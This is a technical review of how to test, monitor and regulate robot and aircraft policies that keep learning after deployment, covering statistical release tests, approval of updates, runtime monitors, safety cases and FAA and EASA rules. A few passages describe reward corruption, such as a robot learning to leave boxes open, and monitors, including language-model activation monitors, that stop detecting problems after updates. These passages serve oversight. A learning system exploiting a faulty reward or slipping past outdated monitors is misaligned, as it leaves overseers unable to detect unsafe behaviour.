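*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) describes the usual steps. The algorithm splits its data into two parts and uses one to choose a candidate policy. It uses the other to calculate an upper bound on g that holds with probability 1 − δ. If the bound is zero or less, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise, it returns "No Solution Found". The split prevents test contamination because the test data are not used to choose the candidate.

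The test data can come from the old policy. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) estimates a new policy's safety from runs of the previous one by changing the weight of each record. Suppose the old policy turned right 20% of the time at a junction and the new one would do so 80% of the time. Each recorded right turn then counts four times, and each left turn counts a quarter. This lets the team evaluate the new policy without exposing anyone to it. But the weights multiply over a sequence of actions. A run with ten such right turns in a row counts about a million times, and the old policy will hardly ever have produced one. The estimate may therefore be very unreliable if the new policy behaves quite differently from the old one.

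The choice of statistical test also matters. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) calls an algorithm "semi-safe" if its guarantee depends on a false but reasonable assumption, as it does with the common t-test. That assumption isn't reasonable for rare accidents. After 50 trials without a failure, the results don't vary, so the t-test puts the upper bound on the failure rate at zero, when the correct bound is about 6%. A general-purpose bound such as Hoeffding's inequality needs about 15,000 clean trials to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%. For a simple count of failures, the exact calculation is the better choice because it needs only 299.

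Comparing candidates with the old policy is a bigger problem in this case. *SNPL* (2025) returns the baseline policy when no candidate passes, and treats this as safe. This makes sense for a company whose current policy works, but if the old policy failed its in-situ test, returning it restores the failure. A candidate can also be clearly better than the old policy and still be unacceptable. If the old robot failed in 5% of missions and the new one fails in 3%, the new one is still over the 1% limit.

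The developer can avoid this by using the requirement itself as the limit, which *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* allows because the user sets the minimum performance. If no candidate passes, the robot stays out of service or runs on its fallback controller. The allowance δ applies to each use of the algorithm, so a robot that runs it every night needs the same correction for repeated testing as before.

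*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out another limit: a Seldonian algorithm can certify a policy it returns, but cannot regulate one that another algorithm trained. A developer who buys a finished policy can still test it, but needs something else, such as an override, to make it safer.

### How acceptable changes add up to a bad one

Comparing each version only with the last can let performance decline, even when the original policy was good. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied this problem in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, after the US Food and Drug Administration proposed letting manufacturers update medical software under a plan it had approved in advance. They borrowed the term *bio-creep* from drug trials, where the tenth drug may be much worse than the first if each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than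 the one before.

The simulated software makes yes-or-no diagnoses. It is scored on sensitivity, the share of ill patients it detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. A new version is acceptable if neither score falls by more than 5 percentage points and at least one rises.

In one simulation, an approval rule that compared each new version only with the latest approved one consistently let quality decline. Each version was 2.5 points worse on one score and 1.25 points better on the other, and the score that got worse alternated. Each change was acceptable by the definition, but two changes lowered both scores by 1.25 points, and 20 approved changes would lower them by 12.5.

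Comparing every candidate with the original version doesn't solve the problem. In another simulation, versions improved for a while and then alternately got worse and better. Almost all of them passed because the original was easy to beat, so the quality of the approved versions also rose and fell.

Feng and colleagues' stricter rules compare a candidate with every version approved so far, starting with the oldest, and stop as soon as it fails a comparison. Because the order is fixed, each comparison can use the candidate's full error allowance, but different candidates have to share a total allowance. One of the rules keeps the expected number of bad approvals below 0.2 within a moving window of 15 time points. When an old test drops out of the window, its share becomes available for a new candidate. With an unlimited window, the remaining allowance would shrink until even good updates had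 little chance of approval.

These rules controlled bio-creep in the simulations, but they did not always perform best. When versions alternately improved and declined, comparing only with the latest version gave the best average performance, because this weaker test approved improvements sooner.

If every version of a robot's policy has to meet a fixed limit, such as "fails in fewer than 1% of missions", small increases in the failure rate can't add up past that limit over many updates. Other properties may have no such limit. If a team accepts any update that brings the robot's arm at most 5 centimetres closer to people, and each one brings it 2 centimetres closer, the arm will be 40 centimetres closer after 20 updates. To prevent this, the team should set a fixed minimum distance or compare each version with the best one it has approved.

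Feng and colleagues assumed that the patients and the source of the data stay the same. The follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), acknowledges that the earlier error control fails if the data change, and proposes approval rules for that case. A robot's surroundings change too, so a developer cannot assume the original guarantee holds.

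### When earlier evidence still counts

Testing every version from scratch may be too expensive. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) says that this seems unaffordable for self-driving vehicles, which change continually. Some standards accept "proven in use" arguments based on earlier operation, but *A Contribution to Probabilistic Dependability Assessment* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, 2024) notes that these standards don't specify how much weight to give the old evidence.

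*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) found that a team's predictions are optimistic if it starts from what it believed about the old version and doesn't count on any improvement, even when the new version is certain to be better.

Suppose the old policy is equally likely to be perfect or to fail in 1% of missions, and learning halves the failure rate in the second case. The new policy is then equally likely to be perfect or to fail in 0.5% of missions. It completes 299 trials without a failure. If the team starts from its belief about the old policy, it expects a failure rate of 0.047% after the test. If it starts from the correct belief about the new policy, it expects 0.091%, nearly twice as much. If the new policy still has a fault, that fault causes failures less often than before, so a clean test is weaker evidence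 that the fault is absent.

Lorenzo Strigini, Peter Bishop, Xingyu Zhao and their colleagues use *conservative Bayesian inference* to avoid this kind of mistake. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a *prior*, a full description of how likely each possible failure rate is before the test. In the conservative version, assessors state only a few beliefs that they can defend. The calculation then covers every prior that fits those beliefs and gives the lowest resulting confidence.

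Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, applied this to a vehicle that moves from winter to summer driving. The assessor is 80% confident that at most one scenario in 10,000 ends in failure in each season, and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. The target is a summer failure rate of at most one in 1,000. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the reported confidence that the vehicle meets this target is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%, about the same effect as 120 more summer scenarios. Further winter driving adds less and less.

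The exact figures seem too high for the beliefs as printed. The following prior fits all of them.

| Prior probability | Winter failure rate | Summer failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 100% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0% | Just above 0.1% |
| 10% | Just above 0.1% | The same as in winter |

With this prior, the confidence is about 83% without the winter evidence and 85% with it, so the reported values cannot be the lowest possible. But the winter evidence is still worth only about 160 summer scenarios, so the main finding still holds that old evidence helps but counts for much less than new evidence.

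This method is of limited use to a developer whose policy has failed, because it assumes that the earlier record contains no failures. The bounds that Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) derive for an old and a new system depend on the same assumption. A later version of the policy that passes and then runs without failures could provide such a record.

The assessor also needs a reason to believe that the change made nothing worse. For Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, the reason was that difficult scenarios were less common in summer (9%) than in winter (14%). They kept the vehicle's software the same and left updates to future work. Such a reason is much harder to find when learning has changed millions of weights. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and Strigini (2024) do consider changes to a system in *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability*. They find that evidence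 from before the change can help substantially while new evidence is scarce, but how much it helps depends on how strongly analysis shows that the change did no harm.

Comparing the two versions directly may provide some of that analysis. *Re-estimation of software reliability after maintenance* proposes running the old and new software on the same random inputs and studying the differences. The new failure rate can't exceed the old one plus the share of missions in which only the new version fails. Most motor commands from two learned policies will differ slightly, so the team has to compare the results of whole missions. A simulator can run thousands of missions, but because of the reality gap, the results may not fully carry over to the target platform.

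Failures have a different effect on a frozen policy and a learning one. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, calculate how many extra clean trials restore an assessor's confidence after a very long clean run ends in one failure. In their scenario, the number approaches

target accuracy / (1 − target accuracy)

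This gives 99 trials for a target of 99% and 9,999 for a target of 99.99%. But the calculation applies only if the software stays the same. If the robot learns from the failure, its earlier successful trials tested a different policy.

Salako and Muhammad also show that records that omit the type of failure can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to be cautious. A log for a braking override should therefore distinguish unnecessary stops from missed obstacles. It should also record the policy version so that assessors can later decide which trials still count.

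Not all evidence depends on the policy's weights.

| Earlier evidence | Use after a learned update |
|---|---|
| Measurements of braking and friction | Still valid if the machine and the floor have not changed |
| Tests of a frozen override | Still valid if they covered the actions the new policy may propose |
| Clean missions by the previous version | Worth a fraction of new trials, if there is a separate reason to think the update did no harm |
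| Failures by the previous version | Useful for checking the repair, but not for estimating the new failure rate |

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes gradual release, in which safe operation on a small scale builds confidence for operating on a larger one. This limits how many people are at risk while there is little evidence of safety, but it doesn't remove the risk to those people. The approach also suits a frozen policy better than one that keeps learning between stages.

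### Testing the learner

Karen Haigh, a consultant on embedded AI, argues that testers should validate the learning process instead of the learned model. She works on radio and radar systems that must respond to signals nobody has seen before, often from an opponent. Haigh (2024) writes in *Assuring Cognitive EW Systems* that such a system "may never be the same twice". *Cognitive RF Systems* (Haigh, 2026) lists what testers should measure, including how much data the system needs, how fast it learns, how well it handles surprises, and whether it can judge its own confidence.

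Haigh doesn't give a sample size, but the earlier arithmetic applies if we treat a whole learning run as one trial. The machine starts with some policy, practises for a set time and ends with another. The run fails if the machine breaks a safety rule along the way or ends with an unacceptable policy. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of runs fail, the team needs 299 clean runs. If each takes two hours, as the walking robot's practice on the lawn did, that is about 600 hours of learning. Hamilton and colleagues used ten random starts for each setup. Even if all ten went well, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 26%.

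Judging whether a learning run ended well takes further testing. If the team tests the final policy from each of the 299 learning runs with 299 missions, it needs 89,401 missions in total. It could instead run one mission after each learning run, and 299 clean results would then show that fewer than 1% of such missions fail on average. But the average could be that low even if one learning run in 200 ended with a policy that fails every time.

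The starting policies matter just as much, because learning here begins with a policy that has failed a safety test, and tests that start only from good policies would not cover that case. If a tenth of the 299 runs start from failing policies, that is only about 30 runs, and the upper bound for such starts is about 10%. To support "below 1%" for failing policies, all 299 runs have to start from them. These policies should also fail for different reasons, such as friction, a heavier load or a delayed sensor, because a learner that copes with one may not cope with another.

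A clean result applies only to runs of the tested length. If each two-hour session has a 1% chance of going wrong, there is a 39% chance that at least one of the robot's 50 sessions in service will go wrong. Changes to the reward, the learning algorithm or the override also require new tests, because they change the process the team validated.

Developers can make the learner easier to validate by restricting what it can change. For systems that have to learn quickly during a mission, Haigh suggests training a large network beforehand, then freezing all but its final layer and retraining only that layer. This leaves fewer ways for learning to go wrong, but it may prevent the policy from learning to correct the failure.

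Haigh's argument is strongest for systems that can't delay learning. In Haigh's field, a system may have to learn from a single observation, with no time for human supervision or for learning after the mission. A robot at a controlled site has time for both. Testing the learner can help developers choose an algorithm and decide how long the robot should practise, but it doesn't replace the 299 clean trials of the final policy.

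## What has to be monitored while the system learns?

An override checks one action at a time, and a release test covers one version of the policy. A robot can pass both checks and still fail more often after its next update, or after someone polishes the warehouse floor. To notice such changes, a team has to monitor five things over many missions: the policy's inputs, the outcomes, the policy itself, the reward and the monitors.

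### Changes in conditions

One workable way to check conditions is to measure how far the policy's current inputs differ from those in its training and test data. An *autoencoder*, a neural network that compresses an image and then tries to reproduce it, can help with this. It reproduces unfamiliar kinds of image badly, so a large error suggests that something has changed.

*Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues, 2023) describes an early prototype at the US Naval Air Warfare Center that used autoencoders. The team wanted software that tracks activity on aircraft carrier decks and keeps learning at sea, but they tested the prototype on small images of rotated digits. Several classifiers each produce an answer, and another network weights the answers by its estimate of each classifier's reliability.

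Each classifier has one set of weights that learns and one that stays fixed. The learned weights replace the fixed ones only if they meet the safety and performance standards and the fixed weights either fail those standards or do worse. A person must also approve this gated update, although a setting can turn off that requirement. A separate monitor keeps re-running a fixed set of test images to detect forgetting, and it can alert users, start retraining or shut the system down.

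An input alarm detects unfamiliar conditions, which are not always unsafe. One classifier learned from 80 pictures of digits rotated by up to 10 degrees. It scored 100% on digits rotated by 10 to 20 degrees and 22% on those rotated by 90 to 120, though both sets were outside its training data. Missing an unsafe condition is worse than flagging a safe one. A floor may look the same to the camera after it is polished, in which case the alarm will not go off even if the robot's braking distance has doubled.

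Retraining made no significant difference when the digits turned another 10 degrees at every time step, but in trials with slower change it kept the classifiers accurate well beyond their original range. The paper gives a shift of 5 to 20 degrees per step for these trials, so it's unclear what made them slower. Goodman and colleagues ran each trial only three times. They did not test the parts of the design that predict future failures and certify the system, so the prototype is evidence only about detection and retraining.

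Once the inputs look too unfamiliar, the machine can switch to a simple rule that engineers already trust. Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020) tried this in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* with a policy that chooses the picture quality of streamed video. The policy did well on networks like those in its training data, but on other networks it usually did worse than a simple rule and sometimes worse than choosing at random.

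One study compared three warning signals: unfamiliar inputs, disagreement among five policies trained the same way, and disagreement among five critics. Repeated warnings made the system switch to a simple rule. In 30 tests on networks unlike the training data, every signal improved both the average and the worst result. Detecting unfamiliar inputs gave the safest performance, while disagreement among policies worked so badly that the average was still below random choice. On familiar networks, all three versions did worse than the policy alone, though still better than the simple rule.

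The video policy did not learn during these tests. If a robot's policy learns a new route, its camera will record different shelves, and the inputs will change even though the warehouse hasn't. Engineers should therefore check whether an input alarm started when the policy was updated.

### Failures, near misses and overrides

The most direct warning is a rise in failures. Suppose a robot passed its tests with a failure rate of 1%, and the team wants to know if the rate has risen to 5%. A *sequential likelihood-ratio test* compares the two possibilities after every mission. A failure is five times as likely at the higher rate, and a success is slightly less likely (95% against 99%), so

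score = 5^failures × 0.96^successes

The team raises the alarm when the score reaches 100. If the rate is still 1%, a score that starts at 1 has at most a 1% chance of reaching 100, however long the test runs.

If the rate has risen to 5%, the natural logarithm of the score grows by about 0.041 per mission on average. It has to reach 4.6, so the alarm takes about

4.6 / 0.041 ≈ 110 missions

By then the robot has failed five or six times. If the learner updates the policy every 50 missions, the policy has changed twice, and the alarm doesn't show which of the three versions is at fault. Wang and colleagues' robots could switch to a new version after every attempt, which would make the problem much worse.

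The delay can also be longer, because after 100 missions at the old rate the score will typically have dropped to about 0.08 and will need about 60 extra missions to recover. The usual remedy is to reset the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. This brings the average delay back to about 100 missions, but the 1% guarantee no longer holds, and the team should expect a false alarm every several thousand missions.

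Near misses and overrides happen more often than failures, so they give an earlier warning. If the override normally acts in 10% of missions and this rises to 30%, a statistical test needs only about 30 missions to detect the change. But if engineers let the robot get closer to people before the override acts, there will be fewer overrides and more risk. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) recommends that the team keep counting violations of the original requirement after such a change. The override count also leaves out any danger the override fails to detect, for example because its friction value is wrong.

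A monitor may also be able to predict a violation before it happens. In *SMARLA*, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) group states in which the critic rates the available actions similarly. A *random forest*, which combines the answers of many decision trees, then learns which groups tend to appear in missions that end in a violation. The researchers tested the method in three simulations, with 1,000 missions each.

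| Simulated task | Violations predicted | False alarms | Average warning before a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 99 of 99 | 11 | 104 steps |
| Driving a weak car up a hill | 132 of 132 | 2 | 74 steps |
| Driving on a motorway | 40 of 59 | 46 | 3 steps |

The motorway task is the most realistic of the three and has the weakest results. The monitor missed about a third of the collisions, and 46 of its 86 alarms were false. Some warnings came only one step before the collision, which may be too late to brake.

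The monitor also needs failures to learn from. Its training data for the motorway included 222 missions that ended in a collision, which can be collected in a simulator but hardly with a real vehicle. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) develops monitors for robots that can be built without examples of failure. These monitors check for behaviour that is inconsistent from one moment to the next and for signs that the task has stalled.

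### Distance from the tested policy

A team can measure how much the policy has changed without running the robot. It keeps a fixed set of recorded situations, gives each one to both the tested version and the current version, and counts how often their actions differ by more than a chosen amount. The team should always compare against the tested version, not only the previous one, so that small changes can't add up unnoticed. It can make this check before an update takes effect, without waiting for failures.

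A large number of changed actions does not necessarily mean that anything is wrong. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) reports that when DQN, a common learning algorithm, learned to play Atari games, a single update typically changed the preferred action in about 10% of states. At that rate, one update would change about 1,000 actions across 10,000 recorded situations. The paper suggests that most of this change may be unnecessary. When two actions have almost equal ratings, a tiny correction can reverse their order. Rotman and colleagues similarly suspect that equally good policies disagreed in their experiment, even on familiar networks.

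A small count can be misleading too. If only one action in 10,000 changes, but it is the response to a person stepping in front of the robot, the update is still unacceptable. The team should set a separate, stricter limit for recordings of people nearby, such as requiring that the robot brake no later than it did before the update in any of them. The check still covers only recorded situations.

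### Whether the reward still measures the task

The reward can become wrong during use even if it was right at the start. For example, dirt on a camera might make the software count open boxes as closed. The robot would then learn to leave boxes open, and the progress chart would show nothing unusual.

The team can check the reward by having a person judge a random sample of missions without seeing the scores. If 5% of the missions the software recorded as successes were failures, checking a random 59 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. But a reviewer who checks only that the cargo arrived could miss dangerous driving on the way. Plotting the reward beside the count of near misses also helps. If both are rising, the robot may be earning its reward by taking risks.

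In Goodman and colleagues' prototype, new images come without correct labels, so the software cannot measure its accuracy in use and relies on the classifiers' trust scores instead. These scores tended to rise and fall with accuracy in the experiments, but the design also adds confidently labelled images to the training data. If a classifier confidently mistakes a 6 for a 9, it may learn from that mistake, and its confidence could stay high while its accuracy falls.

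### Monitors that go out of date

Continued learning can make a monitor unreliable even if the monitor stays the same. In the pole-balancing task, Zolfagharian and colleagues grouped states by sorting the critic's ratings into bands 0.11 wide. An update that raised every rating by 0.11 would move every state into a different group without changing the actions the policy chooses. The monitor would then apply what it had learned about one group to another. It also ignores groups it hasn't seen before, so it might give no warning. Zolfagharian and colleagues trained and tested each monitor on runs of an agent that had finished learning, so their results don't cover this case.

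*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) examines monitors that read a language model's internal activity. Further training often made them unreliable, while storing the same weights with less precision mostly did not. The warning signal was usually still present after training, but it had shifted, so the old monitor no longer detected it. The paper recommends rechecking monitors after any change to the weights. Robot policies are a different kind of network, but the same thing could happen to any monitor that reads a policy's internal values.

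To recheck a monitor, the team runs it on new missions by the current policy and counts its missed failures and false alarms. A good policy produces few failures, which makes the miss rate hard to estimate. Even if the monitor catches all of 20 failures, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 14%. A policy that fails on 1% of missions needs about 2,000 missions to produce 20 failures, and it may have changed 40 times by then. Deliberately difficult tests at a controlled site would produce failures faster.

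Another option is a monitor that also learns. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), the software uses each mission's outcome to adjust the last layer of a failure monitor. It keeps the new layer close to the original and changes the alarm threshold only after a success. It records every score before learning from the outcome, so the scores are a fair test of the monitor. However, the policy stays frozen, and the method assumes that every outcome is reported correctly. If a failure is reported as a success, the monitor could learn to accept it.

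Teams also have to check the override's assumptions. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents monitors that test a learned barrier function against the machine's observed movements, with a statistical guarantee that holds whenever the alarm comes. A learned robot policy had fewer unsafe runs when these monitors were combined with a predefined intervention. The checks averaged 0.43 milliseconds per step, so computing time should rarely be an obstacle.

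### Responses to a warning

A team has four main responses to a warning.

| Response | What changes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop learning | No more updates or random trial actions | The policy behind the warning stays in control |
| Roll back | An earlier version takes over | The earlier version may not suit current conditions |
| Hand over to the fallback controller | The learned policy loses control | The fallback may share the fault, or do little useful work |
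| Withdraw the machine | It no longer works among people | Users lose the service |

Stopping learning is quick and prevents further damage to the policy, but it does not undo earlier updates. Suppose the failure rate has risen from 1% to 5% and the team needs 200 missions to find the cause. If the team only switches learning off, the robot will fail about ten times during those missions. Also restoring the version that failed 1% of the time would reduce that to about two, provided conditions haven't changed.

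Rollback depends on having a safe version to return to. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports experiments with self-improving programs in which the requirements changed partway through. In 20 of 72 cases, the latest version approved under the old requirements was unsafe under the new ones. The version in use was unsafe in 22 cases, and the original, unmodified program was correct in all 72.

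That is some support for keeping the original version available, unless it is the policy that failed its in-situ test. Until a later version passes, the team can only use the fallback controller or withdraw the system.

The right response also depends on the warning. Unfamiliar inputs may justify handing control to the fallback for a few seconds, or limiting the robot to the part of the warehouse it knows. If the reward is wrong, the team has to stop the learning process and restore a version of the system from before the fault began. If a monitor is out of date, the team can keep the system at the last version the monitor worked for. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of systems that learn to predict their surroundings, recommends similar measures, including human review and a narrower range of permitted conditions.

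Goodman and colleagues' monitor can respond to a warning by starting more retraining, which makes sense if the surroundings have changed and the training labels are correct. But an automatic system should not retrain until it or a person has ruled out a faulty reward.

The team should decide on the thresholds and responses before learning starts, when nobody is under pressure to keep the robot working. Some events should require a response regardless of the statistics. For example, if the robot hits someone, the team should withdraw it immediately instead of waiting for the score to reach 100.

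### Safety cases that use live data

Even if the team responds well, it has to update its safety case. In 2015, Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed *dynamic safety cases*, which *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) describes as a way to maintain assurance throughout a system's life. Live measurements show whether each claim still holds. For example, if the team claims that the override works in at least 99% of the situations that need it, the software tracks the success rate and marks the claim when the rate drops too low.

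Denney and Pai's later paper works through an example with an aircraft that steers itself along a runway using a camera. One safeguard disconnects the camera system when it becomes unreliable. The safeguard worked in 24 of 32 tests, so the initial estimate is 75%. After release, an airport relaxes the safeguard to get more aircraft through, and it works as originally specified in only 6 of 10 taxi runs. The new estimate is

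(24 + 6) / (32 + 10) ≈ 71%

The software feeds this into a model of how accidents happen, along with a higher estimate of how often the runway markings are hidden. The calculated risk of running off the side of the runway rises from 1.6 to 2.4 per 100,000 taxi runs, but the official risk category doesn't change. When the airport also delays the emergency braking, the risk reaches about 24 per 100,000, above the acceptable level.

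No aircraft has to leave the runway for any of this to show up. Denney and Pai call the gradual loss of safety margins *practical drift*, and point out that a long run without accidents can hide it. This is the best argument for dynamic safety cases, because a team that waits for accidents will learn of the problem too late. (The figures are only illustrative. Even the starting risk is above the example's own limit for these conditions, which works out at 1 per 100,000.)

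The calculation is less suitable for a policy that keeps learning. The safeguard failed in 40% of the live runs, but the estimated failure rate rose only from 25% to 29%, because the 32 earlier tests still count in full. If the safeguard kept failing at that rate, the estimate would reach 35% only after about 64 live runs. Those earlier tests measured the safeguard before the airport changed it. With a learning policy, tests go out of date in the same way at every update. The team can restart the count for each version, but then it will rarely have enough data to support any claim.

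Denney and Pai also acknowledge that their prototype passes on only the average estimates, without the uncertainty around them, and that their example covers one set of operating conditions instead of the whole system. *CUBICS* (2026) notes that runtime monitors usually report only whether a machine has broken a limit. But a safety case needs an estimate of how likely a failure is.

A dynamic safety case doesn't make the machine safer by itself. *ACCESS* (2024) requires it to report whether its claims still hold but not to take control, so another part of the system has to act on the result. Monitoring can trigger new safety evaluations in some of the projects that *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) reviews. *Towards Safe World Models* finds little direct evidence for going further and automatically recertifying a system after each learned update.

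## How do aviation, defence and road-vehicle rules treat a system that changes after approval?

A dynamic safety case can be updated as a system changes, but a regulator still has to decide what it is approving. In aviation, defence and road transport, approval normally covers one identified version of the machine and its software. A developer can usually let a machine learn at a controlled site before approval. Learning after approval is much harder to reconcile with approval of a single version, even where no rule mentions such learning.

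### Why approval covers a fixed version

An aviation authority approves a design, and each aircraft that leaves the factory has to match it. The test reports, safety analyses and maintenance records all refer to that design and to numbered versions of its software. If one aircraft crashes, investigators can use its version number to find every other aircraft running the same software, which they couldn't do if each aircraft had been learning from its own flights.

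A collision-avoidance system shows how closely evidence can depend on the exact weights of a network. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, worked with simplified versions of ACAS X, which advises pilots how to avoid another aircraft. The original system stores a rating for every possible piece of advice in every situation on a fine grid, and gives the advice with the highest rating. These tables are too big for the computers on current aircraft, so the researchers trained a small neural network to reproduce the advice. They then compared the network with the table at every point on the grid and stored the correct answer wherever the network was wrong. The best networks were right at 97% of the points or more, and the combined system matches the table at all of them. (This doesn't show that the table itself is right, or what happens between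 the points.)

Suppose the grid has a million points and the network gets 970,000 right, so the system stores 30,000 corrections. After further learning, the network gets 980,000 right. If 5,000 of its 20,000 errors are new, no stored correction covers them, and the whole system now gives wrong advice at 5,000 points it used to handle correctly, even though the network has improved. The developer therefore has to repeat the comparison after every update.

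A fixed design can still vary its behaviour. For example, a flight controller may switch between five stored settings as the aircraft speeds up, because engineers can test all five before approval. Approval is harder when the system learns its own settings from experience, because the regulator then has to approve either the new settings one by one or the process that produces them.

### Learned and learning AI

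The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, distinguishes *learned AI*, which doesn't change in the operating environment, from *learning AI*, which does, in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, signed in July 2024. A policy trained with reinforcement learning and then frozen is learned AI, however long the training lasted.

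For learned AI, the developer must show before use that the system is safe across the range of conditions it will meet during its life. Monitoring then continues under the safety programme that already covers the rest of the aircraft. The developer may record data in flight, train the system further on the ground and release an update, but must provide safety evidence for each new version. The FAA accepts that this limits how often a developer can update, and wants methods that match the safety work to the revision. It does not specify how much testing a small revision needs.

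The FAA considers it impossible to qualify each version of a learning AI, so either the safety evidence would have to cover the learning process or the operating environment would have to include its own protection. Covering the learning process resembles Haigh's proposal to test the learner, but the FAA presents it as a research problem, not an available method. It says learning systems may need new regulations, with active monitoring or repeated certification. In 2024 it gave this work a lower priority and expected it to remain at the discovery stage for more than three years, or until at least the second half of 2027.

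The roadmap is a plan, so it doesn't permit or forbid anything. The binding US rules for aircraft equipment mostly specify results. A system has to do its intended job, and its failures must not create an unacceptable hazard. The FAA expects these rules to be adequate for learned AI. The obstacle for learning AI is evidence, because a developer would have to show in advance that a policy the system has not yet learned will meet the same requirements.

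The FAA holds the designer and the maintainer accountable even when the software keeps learning, unless the law assigns responsibility elsewhere. In its roadmap, the FAA warns against describing AI as if it were a person, because this can blur who is responsible. If an aircraft learned a bad response in flight, the manufacturer could not blame the learning algorithm. Apart from the rules, that gives manufacturers a strong commercial reason to prefer frozen versions.

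The restriction matters most for software that controls the aircraft. The roadmap lists maintenance software among existing uses of AI. This software compares a real component with a computer model of it, and according to the roadmap it can do so more thoroughly if it learns over time. An error might send a healthy pump to the workshop, but it might be dangerous if the software could also decide that a worn pump needs no inspection. The risk therefore depends more on what the software is used for than on where it runs.

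A developer could argue that continued learning is acceptable if a backup system that does not learn can override the one that does. The FAA has listed this kind of safeguard, known as runtime assurance, as a research topic, and asks why a backup that can guarantee safety isn't the main system. One reasonable answer is that the backup may be safe but not very useful, like a controller that can only stop the vehicle.

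### Before approval

The FAA encourages developers to gain experience where society accepts more risk, such as with small uncrewed aircraft or experimental aircraft, which don't need the level of assurance required for scheduled passenger flights. A developer could therefore keep training a failed policy on an experimental aircraft, with a test crew and suitable limits on where it flies, then freeze the policy and start the approval process with the new version. The roadmap doesn't discuss failed tests specifically, but nothing in it rules out this use of experimental aircraft.

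Konatala, Müller and colleagues (2024) tested a controller that learned and adjusted itself during flight on a Cessna Citation II, a small business jet that two Dutch institutions operate for research. In *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control*, they describe the flights as the world's first demonstration of an automatic flight control system based on online reinforcement learning in this class of aircraft.

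The controller learns much less than the robot policies in earlier sections. At each step, it estimates how a small change in a control surface affects the aircraft's rotation, using an approximate model of the form

change in rotation ≈ F × previous change in rotation + G × change in control surface

where F and G are the numbers it estimates from recent sensor readings. It then chooses the next change in the control surface by estimating the future cost of tracking errors. For example, suppose that one degree of elevator normally changes the pitch rate by 2 degrees per second, but only by 1.5 after the pilot lowers the flaps. The estimate of G falls, and the controller commands about a third more elevator to get the same response.

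Before flying, the team tested the controller with a simulated aircraft, then tested the generated code, then ran that code in real time with the simulated aircraft. Finally, they connected it to the real aircraft on the ground to check the sensors and control surfaces. During flights, a separate computer received live data so that staff could watch the controller. A certified electronic system sat between the experimental controller and the control surfaces.

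This is a good model for supervised on-platform learning, although the controller was not recovering from a failed test. Konatala and colleagues set 15 design requirements and checked 11, leaving out turbulence and wind, the quality of the controller's response, engine failure and handling qualities. The missing engine-failure test matters because the main reason for building such a controller is to cope with faults. Lowering the flaps or landing gear tests adaptation indirectly by changing the aircraft's behaviour, but the crew chooses when to do it and knows what to expect.

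They also report that no adaptive flight control system had received FAA certification for use in national airspace. An experimental system can be flight-tested with a crew and a certified system as safeguards, but such tests haven't yet led to an approved system that learns in service.

### European proposals and the industry standard

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed specifications for AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. EASA says they are meant to support the use of AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act. The comment period ran from 10 November 2025 to 10 March 2026, according to EASA's consultation list. The specifications are a proposal, so a developer can't treat them as an approved route.

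Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* describes the proposal as the first step of a longer rulemaking task. A second proposal, planned for 2026, is to fit the general framework into the rules for each part of aviation. EASA's summary of the first proposal mentions neither reinforcement learning nor learning in operation, so a developer cannot tell from the summary whether an approved system could keep learning.

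EASA (2026) announced that the third issue of its AI concept paper, a separate, exploratory document, adds reinforcement learning and applications in which the human user may be remote or absent. It invited comments until 12 August 2026. Adding reinforcement learning doesn't mean permitting learning in service, because the method can also produce a policy that is frozen before anyone uses it. The addition matters to a developer who wants approval for such a frozen policy.

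The aviation industry is writing its own standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE International and EUROCAE, the two standards organisations responsible for it, present the seventh draft in *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The first issue covers only models that are trained offline, by supervised learning from labelled data, and don't adapt in use. The committee lists preventing online learning as one of the ways the standard limits risk.

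Besides learning in service, the first issue excludes any policy trained by reinforcement learning, even one the developer has frozen, because the policy learned from rewards instead of labelled examples. The developer could retrain the policy on labelled examples of good actions, but that would be a different development process with its own evidence.

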